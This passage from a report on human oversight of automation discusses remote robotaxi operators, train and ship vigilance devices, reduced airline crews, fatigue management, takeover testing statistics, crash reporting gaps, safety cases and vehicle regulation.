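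Calls may also get harder as the automation improves. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions involved unusual static obstacles, and the company says these now make up about 6%. This is an example of Bainbridge's irony, in which the software learns to handle the routine cases and leaves staff with the difficult ones. Before adding vehicles because each one calls less often, a manager should check whether the remaining calls take longer.

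This model doesn't apply to remote drivers or to staff who must intervene within seconds, since they can't leave a vehicle waiting in a queue.

### Train cabs and vigilance devices

On a Grade 2 railway, such as London's Victoria line, the driver in the cab handles the doors and starts the train, but might not touch the speed controls for most of a shift. This is likely to cause passive fatigue. However, the signalling system enforces speed limits and keeps trains apart whatever the driver does, so a drowsy train driver is less dangerous than a drowsy driver in a Level 2 car. The driver's attention matters most for hazards the system can't detect, such as a person on the track or a coat caught in a door.

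Drivers on conventional lines have less protection. Calvert and colleagues cite research linking many cases of trains passing red signals to fatigue or sleepiness.

Vigilance devices are meant to stop a train if its driver becomes incapacitated. The oldest kind, the dead man's handle or pedal, applies the brakes when the driver releases it. In 2003 a driver near Waterfall, south of Sydney, probably had a heart attack, and the weight of his legs held the pedal down. The train left the track at about 117 km/h on a curve with a 60 km/h limit, and seven people died, including the driver.

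Newer devices require the driver to do something at intervals, such as releasing and pressing a pedal. European technical rules allow up to 60 seconds without any action before the device responds. If it then gives the driver five seconds to react to a warning, a train at 160 km/h travels 2.9 kilometres between the driver's last action and the start of braking, and about another kilometre before it stops. Using the ordinary controls usually resets the timer, but drivers on automated lines seldom use them, so the device may prompt them about 60 times an hour.

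A response shows that someone in the cab could make a simple movement at that moment, but not that the driver saw the last signal or would notice a person on the track. Pressing a pedal every minute can become a habit that takes little attention, and the warning may rouse a dozing driver only long enough to press it. A missing response is much better evidence about the driver's state, because an alert driver has a strong reason to avoid an emergency stop.

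In Croydon in 2016, a tram driver probably lost awareness before a sharp curve, and the tram overturned, killing seven passengers. Its dead man's device did not intervene. The operator later fitted cameras that monitor drivers' eyes, which can detect long eye closures sooner than a dead man's pedal can.

Britain's Automatic Warning System sounds a horn before a caution or red signal and brakes the train unless the driver presses a button, but drivers have sometimes pressed the button and then passed the red signal. A safer system would brake the train automatically before a red signal and use a vigilance device only to check whether the driver needs help.

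### One pilot in the cruise

Aircraft manufacturers want airlines to be able to leave one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other sleeps. EASA, the European regulator, calls this "extended minimum-crew operations". It calls a flight with only one pilot from start to finish a "single-pilot operation". Two-pilot crews may already take turns napping in the cockpit, but European guidance limits each nap to 45 minutes. The proposed rest periods would last about two and a half hours.

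EASA commissioned a study of whether letting one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other rests could be as safe as having both on duty. Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that researchers can't currently demonstrate equivalent safety. The main problems they identified were detecting incapacity, replacing the checks that pilots make on each other, and sleep inertia.

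Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”*, tested what happens when the resting pilot has to help soon after waking. Five crews flew a simulated Airbus A320 from 6 a.m., after an average of 3.6 hours' sleep. For three crews, news that their destination had closed cut the rest period short after 67 minutes, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews completed the rest period and had the same emergency 40 minutes after it ended. The table gives the average time from the fire warning to each step, in minutes.

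| Step | Rest completed (2 crews) | Rest cut short (3 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Fire button pressed | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| First extinguisher released | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Second extinguisher released | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Fire warning cleared | 2.3 | 6.1 |

Both groups took about the same time to complete the urgent steps. Most of the difference in the last row comes from one crew that took 11 minutes, and Fischer and colleagues say this step isn't time-critical. But in one crew the newly woken pilot judged himself unfit to act, so his colleague had to do both jobs and check his own work.

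Five crews are far too few to show that waking has no effect. The researchers had hoped to test ten crews in both conditions, and they ran no significance tests. None of the pilots with usable sleep recordings woke from deep sleep, which is the worst case. Zon and Roelen cite earlier research in which sleep inertia lasted up to 35 minutes. They doubt that pilots would obey a rule to stay out of decisions for a fixed time after waking, particularly if the captain had been the one sleeping and the aircraft had a fault.

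Four of the five pilots also reported high levels of fatigue while alone at the controls, and some thought they had briefly fallen asleep. They had slept little and couldn't use caffeine or snacks to stay alert, so the result may overstate the problem. They also avoided moving about or calling the cabin for fear of waking their colleague. This suggests that resting outside the cockpit would be better for both pilots, although the sleeping pilot would then take longer to return in an emergency.

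In a 1971 study cited by Zon and Roelen, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Zon and Roelen found no equipment that could match a human colleague at detecting this. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but if incapacity began at a random moment, the next check would be 7.5 minutes away on average. Cargo flights may also have no cabin crew. A prompt that the pilot must answer, like those used in trains, could detect a pilot who doesn't respond at all, but would probably miss one who is only confused.

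Some emergencies leave a resting pilot no time to wake up properly. After a rapid loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, in which the pilot would have to wake, realise what was wrong and put on a mask. Toilet breaks could also be a problem, because healthy pilots go a little over two hours between them on average, and a pilot who is alone for two and a half hours can't leave the controls.

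In a separate experiment on failures during cruise, one pilot working alone chose an unsuitable diversion airport. The crew corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot returned.

The case for reduced crews is that modern aircraft already fly the cruise automatically and could carry further systems to detect incapacity, keep the aircraft stable and reduce workload. Manufacturers didn't give the researchers details of these systems, so the study couldn't estimate how well they would work. Its failure to demonstrate equivalent safety therefore doesn't prove that reduced crews are unsafe. EASA also limits its conclusion to current cockpit designs. It plans to concentrate on better cockpit technology for two-pilot crews, and says a future "Smart Cockpit" could allow new arrangements if its safety benefit is first proven in ordinary flights.

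Opponents argue that regulators shouldn't remove a working safeguard to save money. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, says that putting economic gains first tends to harm flight safety, and that technology should improve safety rather than merely maintain it. Pilots have an interest in keeping their jobs, but manufacturers and airlines have a commercial interest too. The savings are also uncertain. Zon and Roelen don't expect economic benefits unless regulators also relax the limits on flight time, and they found no sign of plans to do so.

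FLYER reports that the association thinks the idea of single-pilot airliners has stalled for now. Flying with only one pilot on board would be a much bigger step, because there would be no colleague to wake if the pilot fell ill.

### Watchkeeping at sea and from the shore

A ship's officer on watch has a job much like supervising a Level 2 car, with an autopilot holding the course through hours of darkness and little traffic. On many small cargo ships, the work pattern makes this harder because two officers alternate, six hours on and six hours off, for weeks. Each gets 12 hours off a day, but has to sleep, eat, wash and do paperwork in six-hour breaks. Project Horizon, a European study completed in 2012, put 90 officers through simulated voyages and found this pattern more tiring than four hours on and eight off. Some officers fell asleep on watch under both patterns.

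A bridge watch alarm is the maritime version of a train's vigilance device. Under international standards, the officer has to reset it at intervals of 3 to 12 minutes. If the officer doesn't respond to a flashing light within 15 seconds, an alarm sounds on the bridge. After another 15 seconds, the system alerts a backup officer or the captain. With the longest interval, up to 12.5 minutes can pass before anyone else is alerted. At 15 knots a ship covers 5.8 kilometres in that time, which is acceptable in mid-ocean but not in a narrow channel.

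In 2013 the cargo ship Danio ran aground off north-east England after its chief officer fell asleep alone on watch with the bridge watch alarm off. He and the captain had been working six hours on and six hours off. Even when the alarm is on, resetting it shows only that someone is awake enough to press a button or move about, not that the officer has noticed a ship on a collision course.

Remote centres could move some of this work ashore, where staff can sleep at home and avoid seasickness. Norway's Massterly set up such a centre for ships including the electric container vessel Yara Birkeland. Officers ashore have more time to respond than remote car drivers because dangerous situations at sea usually take minutes to develop. But they can't feel a change in the engine's vibration or inspect a leak in person, and a ship without a crew may be hours from help. One officer could supervise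 several ships in open water, but might have to concentrate on a single ship near a port. Staffing should therefore depend on how many ships could need close attention at once, as with robotaxis in fog.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has been writing a code for autonomous ships. Under its 2025 timetable, governments would adopt a voluntary version in May 2026 and a mandatory one by July 2030, which would take effect in January 2032. With no binding international code until 2032 at the earliest, anyone planning a remote centre needs the agreement of the country where the ship is registered. During the drafting, governments agreed that each ship should have a human master, who may be ashore, but they would still have to decide how much fatigue is acceptable in that master.

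### Hours limits and fatigue risk management

Existing limits on hours are only a partial guide to staffing. International rules require seafarers to have at least 10 hours of rest in any 24 hours and 77 hours in any seven days. They may split the daily rest into two periods, one at least six hours long. These rules allow seafarers to work six hours on and six off, and in principle to work a 91-hour week. US lorry drivers may drive for at most 11 hours after 10 hours off duty, but this limit doesn't cover the 12-hour shifts of Aurora's assistants, because they don't drive.

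Hours limits are easy to check and hard for a manager to argue with, but they usually take too little account of time of day and sleep. A simple 12-hour limit treats a night shift the same as a day shift. Someone who gets up at 8 a.m. and starts a 12-hour shift at 7 p.m. has been awake for 20 hours by 4 a.m., while a colleague on the day shift may have been awake for only ten hours at the same point in the shift.

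In fatigue risk management, the employer uses rosters, sleep records, staff reports and incidents to find out when people are likely to be impaired, then changes the work and checks whether the change helped. This can show that a legal shift is dangerous, or that a long one is safe because staff sleep properly beforehand. ICAO allows airlines to depart from standard limits under an approved system of this kind.

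Critics worry that employers will use fatigue risk management to justify longer hours, and the risk is real where staff are afraid to report fatigue or where the employer chooses the evidence. A small remote centre may also have too few incidents to learn from. Fatigue risk management therefore works best within fixed limits on shift length and minimum rest, which the employer can tighten freely but can loosen only with a regulator's approval.

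Remote centres have unusually good evidence on staff performance because their software already records every call. Waymo measures how accurate its agents are and how long they take. If the same type of call takes 2 minutes at 10 p.m. and 2.5 minutes at 4 a.m., the centre needs more staff or fewer vehicles at 4 a.m., even if nobody has reported feeling tired. Managers need to compare similar calls, since night work may bring more roadworks and drunk passengers. They should avoid rewarding speed alone, because a tired agent can keep calls short by approving whatever the vehicle proposes.

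## Testing oversight and making the case that it is safe

A remote control centre can learn from every call it handles only once its vehicles are on the road. Before then, a developer has to show that people can do the tasks the system leaves to them, and it has to keep checking after customers start using the system.

### From a claim to a test plan

A claim such as "drivers respond well to takeover requests" is too vague to fail a test. A testable version specifies the people, the conditions, the response and the acceptable failure rate. An example is "when licensed drivers have been reading for an hour on a motorway, by day or night, fewer than 1% fail to take control safely within 10 seconds of a request."

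The developer should define failure before collecting any data. Two ISO technical reports, both numbered 21959, can help. One sets out common concepts for describing human performance and state in automated driving, and the other gives advice on designing handover experiments. Neither sets a pass mark, so a developer can follow both and still have an unsafe system. ISO's definition of takeover time also leaves room for choice. Takeover time ends when manual driving starts, and *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* reports that researchers interpret that point differently.

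Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, found similar differences across 36 simulator studies. For instance, some researchers counted braking as a response once it reached 2% of maximum pressure, and others once it reached 10%.

The definition also has to cover awkward cases. In a simulator experiment, Liang and colleagues recorded 513 takeovers and dropped 16 in which the driver took control before the request or forgot to press the button that switched modes. That was reasonable in a study of what influences performance, but in a safety test a driver who forgets the button has failed. Even if this happened in only half of the 16, it would be 1.6% of all takeovers, more than the example claim allows.

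The participants should resemble the people who will use the system. Liang and colleagues accepted only people who could drive without glasses, probably because participants had to wear eye-tracking glasses. But carmakers also sell to people with poor eyesight. Soares and colleagues sorted the results they reviewed into four groups, and the average age of participants was between 36 and 39 in every group. They suspected that many studies had used small samples of volunteers who were easy to recruit, such as students or a carmaker's own staff.

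Testing every combination of adverse factors is rarely practical. Fatigue, reading, darkness and rain, each present or absent, give 16 combinations, and testing 300 people in each would require 4,800 participants. A more practical plan is to compare all 16 in a simulator with small groups, then use large samples for the two or three worst combinations that users will actually meet.

Takeover time alone is a poor measure of success. Two groups of results in the review had nearly the same mean takeover time, 2.54 and 2.64 seconds, but mean crash rates of 15.4% and 1.7%. Participants in the first group more often had to do a non-driving task. These crash rates come from only 10 and 8 results, because researchers reported a crash rate for 22 of the 150 mean takeover times in the review. A test plan should therefore set limits for crashes, near misses, hard braking and lane departures as well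 as for late responses.

The decisive tests should come after weeks of ordinary use, since the drivers in the Volvo study took about a fortnight to become careless. Each person should get only one surprise event, because people respond faster the second time. Some of these events should be silent failures, in which the automation makes a mistake without issuing a take-over request. de Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021), in *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?*, point out that 93% of published take-over times followed a request. In US road tests, by contrast, drivers started three-quarters of about 160,000 disengagements themselves. Those were mostly trained safety drivers who intervened early, so the proportion will differ for private owners. But a Level 2 driver depends entirely on noticing silent failures.

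### Why simulators, tracks and roads give different times

| Setting | Best use | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Dangerous hazards, impaired drivers, exact repeats | No real danger, and often no motion |
| Test track | Real braking and steering around soft obstacles | Little traffic, and participants expect something to happen |
| Public road with a safety driver | Real traffic and controls | Someone is watching, and researchers can't stage emergencies |
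| Customers' own cars | Habits after weeks of use, rare events | Little control over conditions, and missing data |

A simulator has absolute validity if an effect is the same size in the simulator as on the road. It has relative validity if the effect goes in the same direction or has a similar relative size. For example, if reading slows drivers by 1 second in the simulator and 0.6 seconds on the road, researchers can use the simulator to show that reading is a problem but not to set a time budget.

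Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, compared 26 people in a simulator with 12 others in a Tesla on British motorways. Every 30 to 45 seconds, they received a spoken and visual prompt to hand over control or take it back. The median time to take control was 4.56 seconds in the simulator and 3.08 seconds on the road.

Factors other than real danger may explain much of this gap. People in the simulator could switch off the automation only by pressing a touchscreen button, while those in the Tesla could also brake, steer or push a stalk. The road drivers had completed extra training for insurance purposes and had used driver assistance before. None of the requests was urgent, and the researchers told both groups to respond only when they felt it was safe.

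The results don't provide a conversion factor either. Simulator times were 48% longer for taking control but 32% longer for handing it over.

Eriksson and colleagues reported strong correlations between simulator and road times, and concluded that simulators have high relative validity. But they sorted both sets of times from fastest to slowest before correlating them. Any two lists sorted this way will correlate strongly, so the result mainly shows that the two sets of times were distributed similarly. It can't show that a person who is slow in a simulator will be slow on the road, because different people drove in the simulator and on the road.

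Simulators also do not necessarily err on the safe side. Some of the fastest real-road times come from professional test drivers. Participants in both of Eriksson's settings expected another request within a minute. In the takeover experiments that de Winter and colleagues checked, the median driving time was 36 minutes including practice, which gave people little time to tire. An owner who has been reading for two hours could easily be slower than anyone in these studies.

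In *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues studied 17 people on a test track to find out whether the delayed responses and harsher swerves that follow automation in simulators also occur in a real car. A study of that size can detect a large change in typical behaviour but provides little evidence about rare failures.

De Winter and colleagues have a more basic objection to takeover experiments. A seven-second time budget at 120 km/h means the car has recognised an obstacle 233 metres ahead. They argue that a car that can do that reliably should be able to brake by itself, so it is unclear why it would hand a dangerous situation to a person. They suspect that researchers like budgets of five to seven seconds because these produce tidy data, whereas shorter budgets cause too many crashes and longer ones let response times vary too much.

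The objection is convincing for a stationary car in the lane. It is weaker for a failing sensor or confusing roadworks, where the car may be able to slow down but not find a way to continue. A developer can answer the objection by testing only the handovers that the real system would request, with the notice its sensors or maps would give.

### Testing sleepy, ill and intoxicated people

Simulators let researchers test people who would be dangerous on the road, but the risk doesn't end with the session. Someone who has stayed up all night needs a lift home. Participants who have drunk alcohol should stay until a breath test shows they can leave safely, and should agree to this before their first drink. A person with Parkinson's disease shouldn't skip a dose for an experiment, but researchers can schedule a session for when the usual dose is wearing off. They can also recruit nurses or drivers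 at the end of a night shift, who would be tired anyway.

Tests in real vehicles need stronger precautions, such as foam or inflated-fabric obstacles and a second set of pedals. The Department for Transport review suggests using closed tracks for unusual cases that would be hard to test safely and ethically on public roads.

De Winter and colleagues doubt that an ethics board would approve a typical surprise takeover test in a real car without extreme precautions. They ask why companies may sell such cars to the public if researchers may not do this to volunteers. The comparison is not quite fair, because an experimenter creates the hazard on purpose, while a car on sale should meet one rarely and usually cope with it. But unlike volunteers, the people in the car ahead have not consented. If a company can't ethically test a dangerous handover, it should design the car so that safety doesn't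 depend on it.

Ethical rules also leave gaps in the evidence. The alcohol experiment excluded heavy drinkers, for good reasons, but some of them will buy these cars. Developers should list the groups they excluded and treat them as untested rather than assume the average result applies to them.

### How many trials are enough

If trials are independent and each has the same chance p of failure, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence, roughly 3/n. No failures in 300 trials therefore supports a failure rate below about 1%, and supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no failures. The table shows how many more trials are needed if some people fail.

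| Failures seen | Trials needed to support a rate below 1% | Trials needed to support a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

By the same calculation, even if all 12 people in the Tesla had responded, the true failure rate could have been as high as 22%. For the 17 people on the test track, the limit would be 16%.

A good system can easily fail a test that allows no failures. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, half the 1% target, the chance of completing 300 trials without a failure is only 22%. The developer should therefore plan a larger test that allows a few failures, and fix the number in advance. Adding participants after a bad result until the figures look acceptable would invalidate the stated confidence level.

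Repeated tests of the same people count for less than they seem to. With 30 people tested ten times each, the effective number of trials is

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where n is the total number of trials, m is the number per person, and r measures how similar one person's results are. If r is 0.3, the 300 trials are worth only about 81, and no failures would support a rate below 3.7% instead of 1%. If some people always fail and everyone else always copes, r is 1 and the trials are worth only 30.

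The limit also applies separately to each group. If 30 of 300 participants are over 75 and none of them fails, the failure rate for people over 75 could still be almost 10%.

Researchers are unlikely to keep 3,000 people awake until 4 a.m. to test a claimed failure rate of 0.1%. Fitting a curve to a smaller group's response times gives only a rough estimate of such low rates. It is usually better to make a weaker claim about the person and rely on a vehicle that can stop by itself, since engineers can test a stopping manoeuvre thousands of times without needing tired participants.

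### A worked safety chain

A safety chain multiplies the chances of everything that has to go wrong before someone gets hurt. Suppose a Level 3 car makes 0.1 takeover requests an hour. The driver answers 1.2% of them too late, the estimate given earlier for older readers with a 10-second budget. The car then attempts a minimal risk manoeuvre, which fails 1% of the time. The rate of harmful outcomes is

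0.1 × 0.012 × 0.01 = 0.000012 an hour

or 12 per million hours. For 100,000 cars that each drive themselves for 200 hours a year, this would mean 240 harmful outcomes annually.

If fatigue triples the share of late answers to 3.6%, the rate rises to 36 per million hours. This still assumes that the stopping manoeuvre is equally reliable whether or not the driver is late, which is doubtful because a common cause such as fog can both delay the driver and make the stop fail. If a tenth of late answers come in conditions where 20% of stops fail, and 1% fail otherwise, the average failure rate after a late answer is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%.

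| Assumptions | Late answers | Failed stops | Harmful outcomes per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1.2% | 1% | 12 |
| Fatigue triples late answers | 3.6% | 1% | 36 |
| Fatigue, and stops fail more often in bad conditions | 3.6% | 2.9% | 104 |

Engineers who test the stopping manoeuvre only on a dry track would measure the 1% but not the 2.9%. They should test it on the roads, at the hours and in the weather in which people are most likely to respond late.

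The chain also leaves out drivers who respond in time but badly. If one in 1,000 timely takeovers ends in a crash, that adds 0.1 × 0.988 × 0.001, or about 99 harmful outcomes per million hours. This is eight times the original total, and shortening takeover times would not reduce it. The chain also omits hazards that the car does not detect and therefore makes no takeover request for. Poor responses and undetected hazards each need a separate calculation.

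Road use can test the total rate of harmful outcomes. By the rule of three, 250,000 hours without a harmful outcome would support a rate below 12 per million hours. A fleet of 1,250 cars, each driven for 200 hours, could provide those hours in a year, provided the manufacturer hears about every crash.

### What crash reports leave out

US manufacturers often don't learn of every crash. Since July 2021, they have had to report a crash to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, if a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of it and the crash involved a death, a hospital trip, an airbag deployment, a towed vehicle or a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian or cyclist. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, according to the NTSB. The next highest figure was 99, and nine manufacturers had each reported fewer than ten.

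These numbers don't show that Tesla's system is the most dangerous. Tesla's cars automatically send crash data to the company, and 83% of Tesla's reports came from this data. Other manufacturers rely more on customers' complaints, insurance claims and news stories. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes, since more than half of the 2023 models from nine large manufacturers were equipped for Level 2 driving.

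Better detection may not explain the whole difference. Without the reports that came from automatic data, Tesla would still have had about 415, four times as many as any other manufacturer. Tesla may have more cars using the system, or its drivers may use it more. Its cars may also crash more often per mile, but the reports don't show whether they do, because manufacturers don't have to say how far people drive with the automation on.

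Ford's experience shows how easily a manufacturer can miss a crash. It learned of the fatal San Antonio crash almost two weeks later, from an online forum post. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when NTSB investigators contacted it. Ford's data programmes didn't transmit whether an airbag had deployed. The car in Philadelphia did call the emergency services automatically, but the crash data it sent to Ford didn't include whether BlueCruise was on.

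The recorders inside the cars also left gaps. In San Antonio, the BlueCruise module saved nothing about the crash, and investigators couldn't find out why. In Philadelphia, the module worked, but it was designed to keep only the last two seconds before impact. Without Ford's help, neither the police nor NTSB could have established that the automation was on in either car.

US rules for event data recorders, the devices that store speed and braking around a crash, don't cover automation. In 2024 NHTSA lengthened the required recording from 5 to 20 seconds but added nothing about Level 2 systems, and in 2025 it dropped a plan to consider doing so. NTSB notes that recorders in all new passenger cars in the EU have had to capture the status of safety systems since July 2024. UN Regulation 157 also requires Level 3 cars to log takeover requests and minimal risk manoeuvres. A manufacturer can use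 these logs to work out how often real drivers fail to respond, but not whether they were asleep or watching a film.

In April 2026, NTSB asked NHTSA to require that new cars capable of Level 2 driving notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes, and that their recorders store driver alerts, system faults and whether the automation was available and engaged. This would give a much better count of crashes. But NTSB also closed its 2017 request for reports of the miles driven with automation on, and the new recommendations don't repeat it. Without that mileage, even a complete list of crashes isn't enough to calculate a crash rate.

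### Building a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones and shows what supports each. The table gives part of a safety case for the Level 3 car in the worked example.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers answer all but 1.2% of requests in time | Surprise trials after weeks of use, including older and tired drivers | Excluded participants, or repeated trials of a few people |
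| Timely takeovers are safe | Crashes, near misses and lane departures in the same trials | Results that cover speed alone |
| The car stops safely in 99% of the remaining cases | Stopping tests in bad weather and at night | Tests only on a dry track |
| The manufacturer will find out if these figures are wrong | Automatic crash reports and hours of use | Crashes it never hears about |

Safety cases suit human oversight because no single test can cover it. Their main weakness is that the developer usually writes the case and can choose favourable evidence. An independent reviewer with the power to reject the case reduces this problem. The case should state in advance what will happen if a figure turns out to be wrong. For example, if logs show that drivers answer 3% of requests late, the manufacturer could switch the system off at night until it finds the reason.

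### What the law asks developers to show

Under the EU's type-approval system, an authority has to approve a vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. For fully automated vehicles, EU rules from 2022 require evidence of a safe design, a safety management system and reports from vehicles in use. They give an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours. In the worked example, the car would meet that limit only if no more than one in 120 of its harmful outcomes were fatal. Showing that a car meets the limit from driving data alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, so regulators also ask for arguments and simulations. The 2022 rules don't cover Level 3 cars, and neither they nor Regulation 157 sets a maximum share of users who may fail to respond.

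Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force, sets a general standard that self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. The standard concerns how the vehicle drives, so the detailed requirements will determine what evidence developers need about users.

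US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and no federal standard requires them to prove that a driver can supervise the automation. The NTSB has asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines on Level 2 systems, including designs that keep drivers engaged and maximum speeds based on what the whole system can do. Guidelines wouldn't bind manufacturers, although courts might take them into account after a crash.

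Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight, doesn't apply directly to type-approved vehicles. It requires high-risk AI systems to let people understand their limits, resist relying on them too much, and override or stop them. However, Article 2, as adopted in 2024, exempts products covered by certain existing transport laws, including the type-approval rules for motor vehicles, from most of the Act's requirements. The EU must instead take the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, into account when it writes certain future vehicle rules. The same applies to aircraft, railways and marine equipment.

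A vehicle developer can still use Article 14 as a checklist, but it doesn't specify a failure rate or a test. The article is more likely to apply directly in a remote control centre, because AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance can count as high-risk. Software that scores remote operators on their speed or alertness may therefore need human oversight itself.
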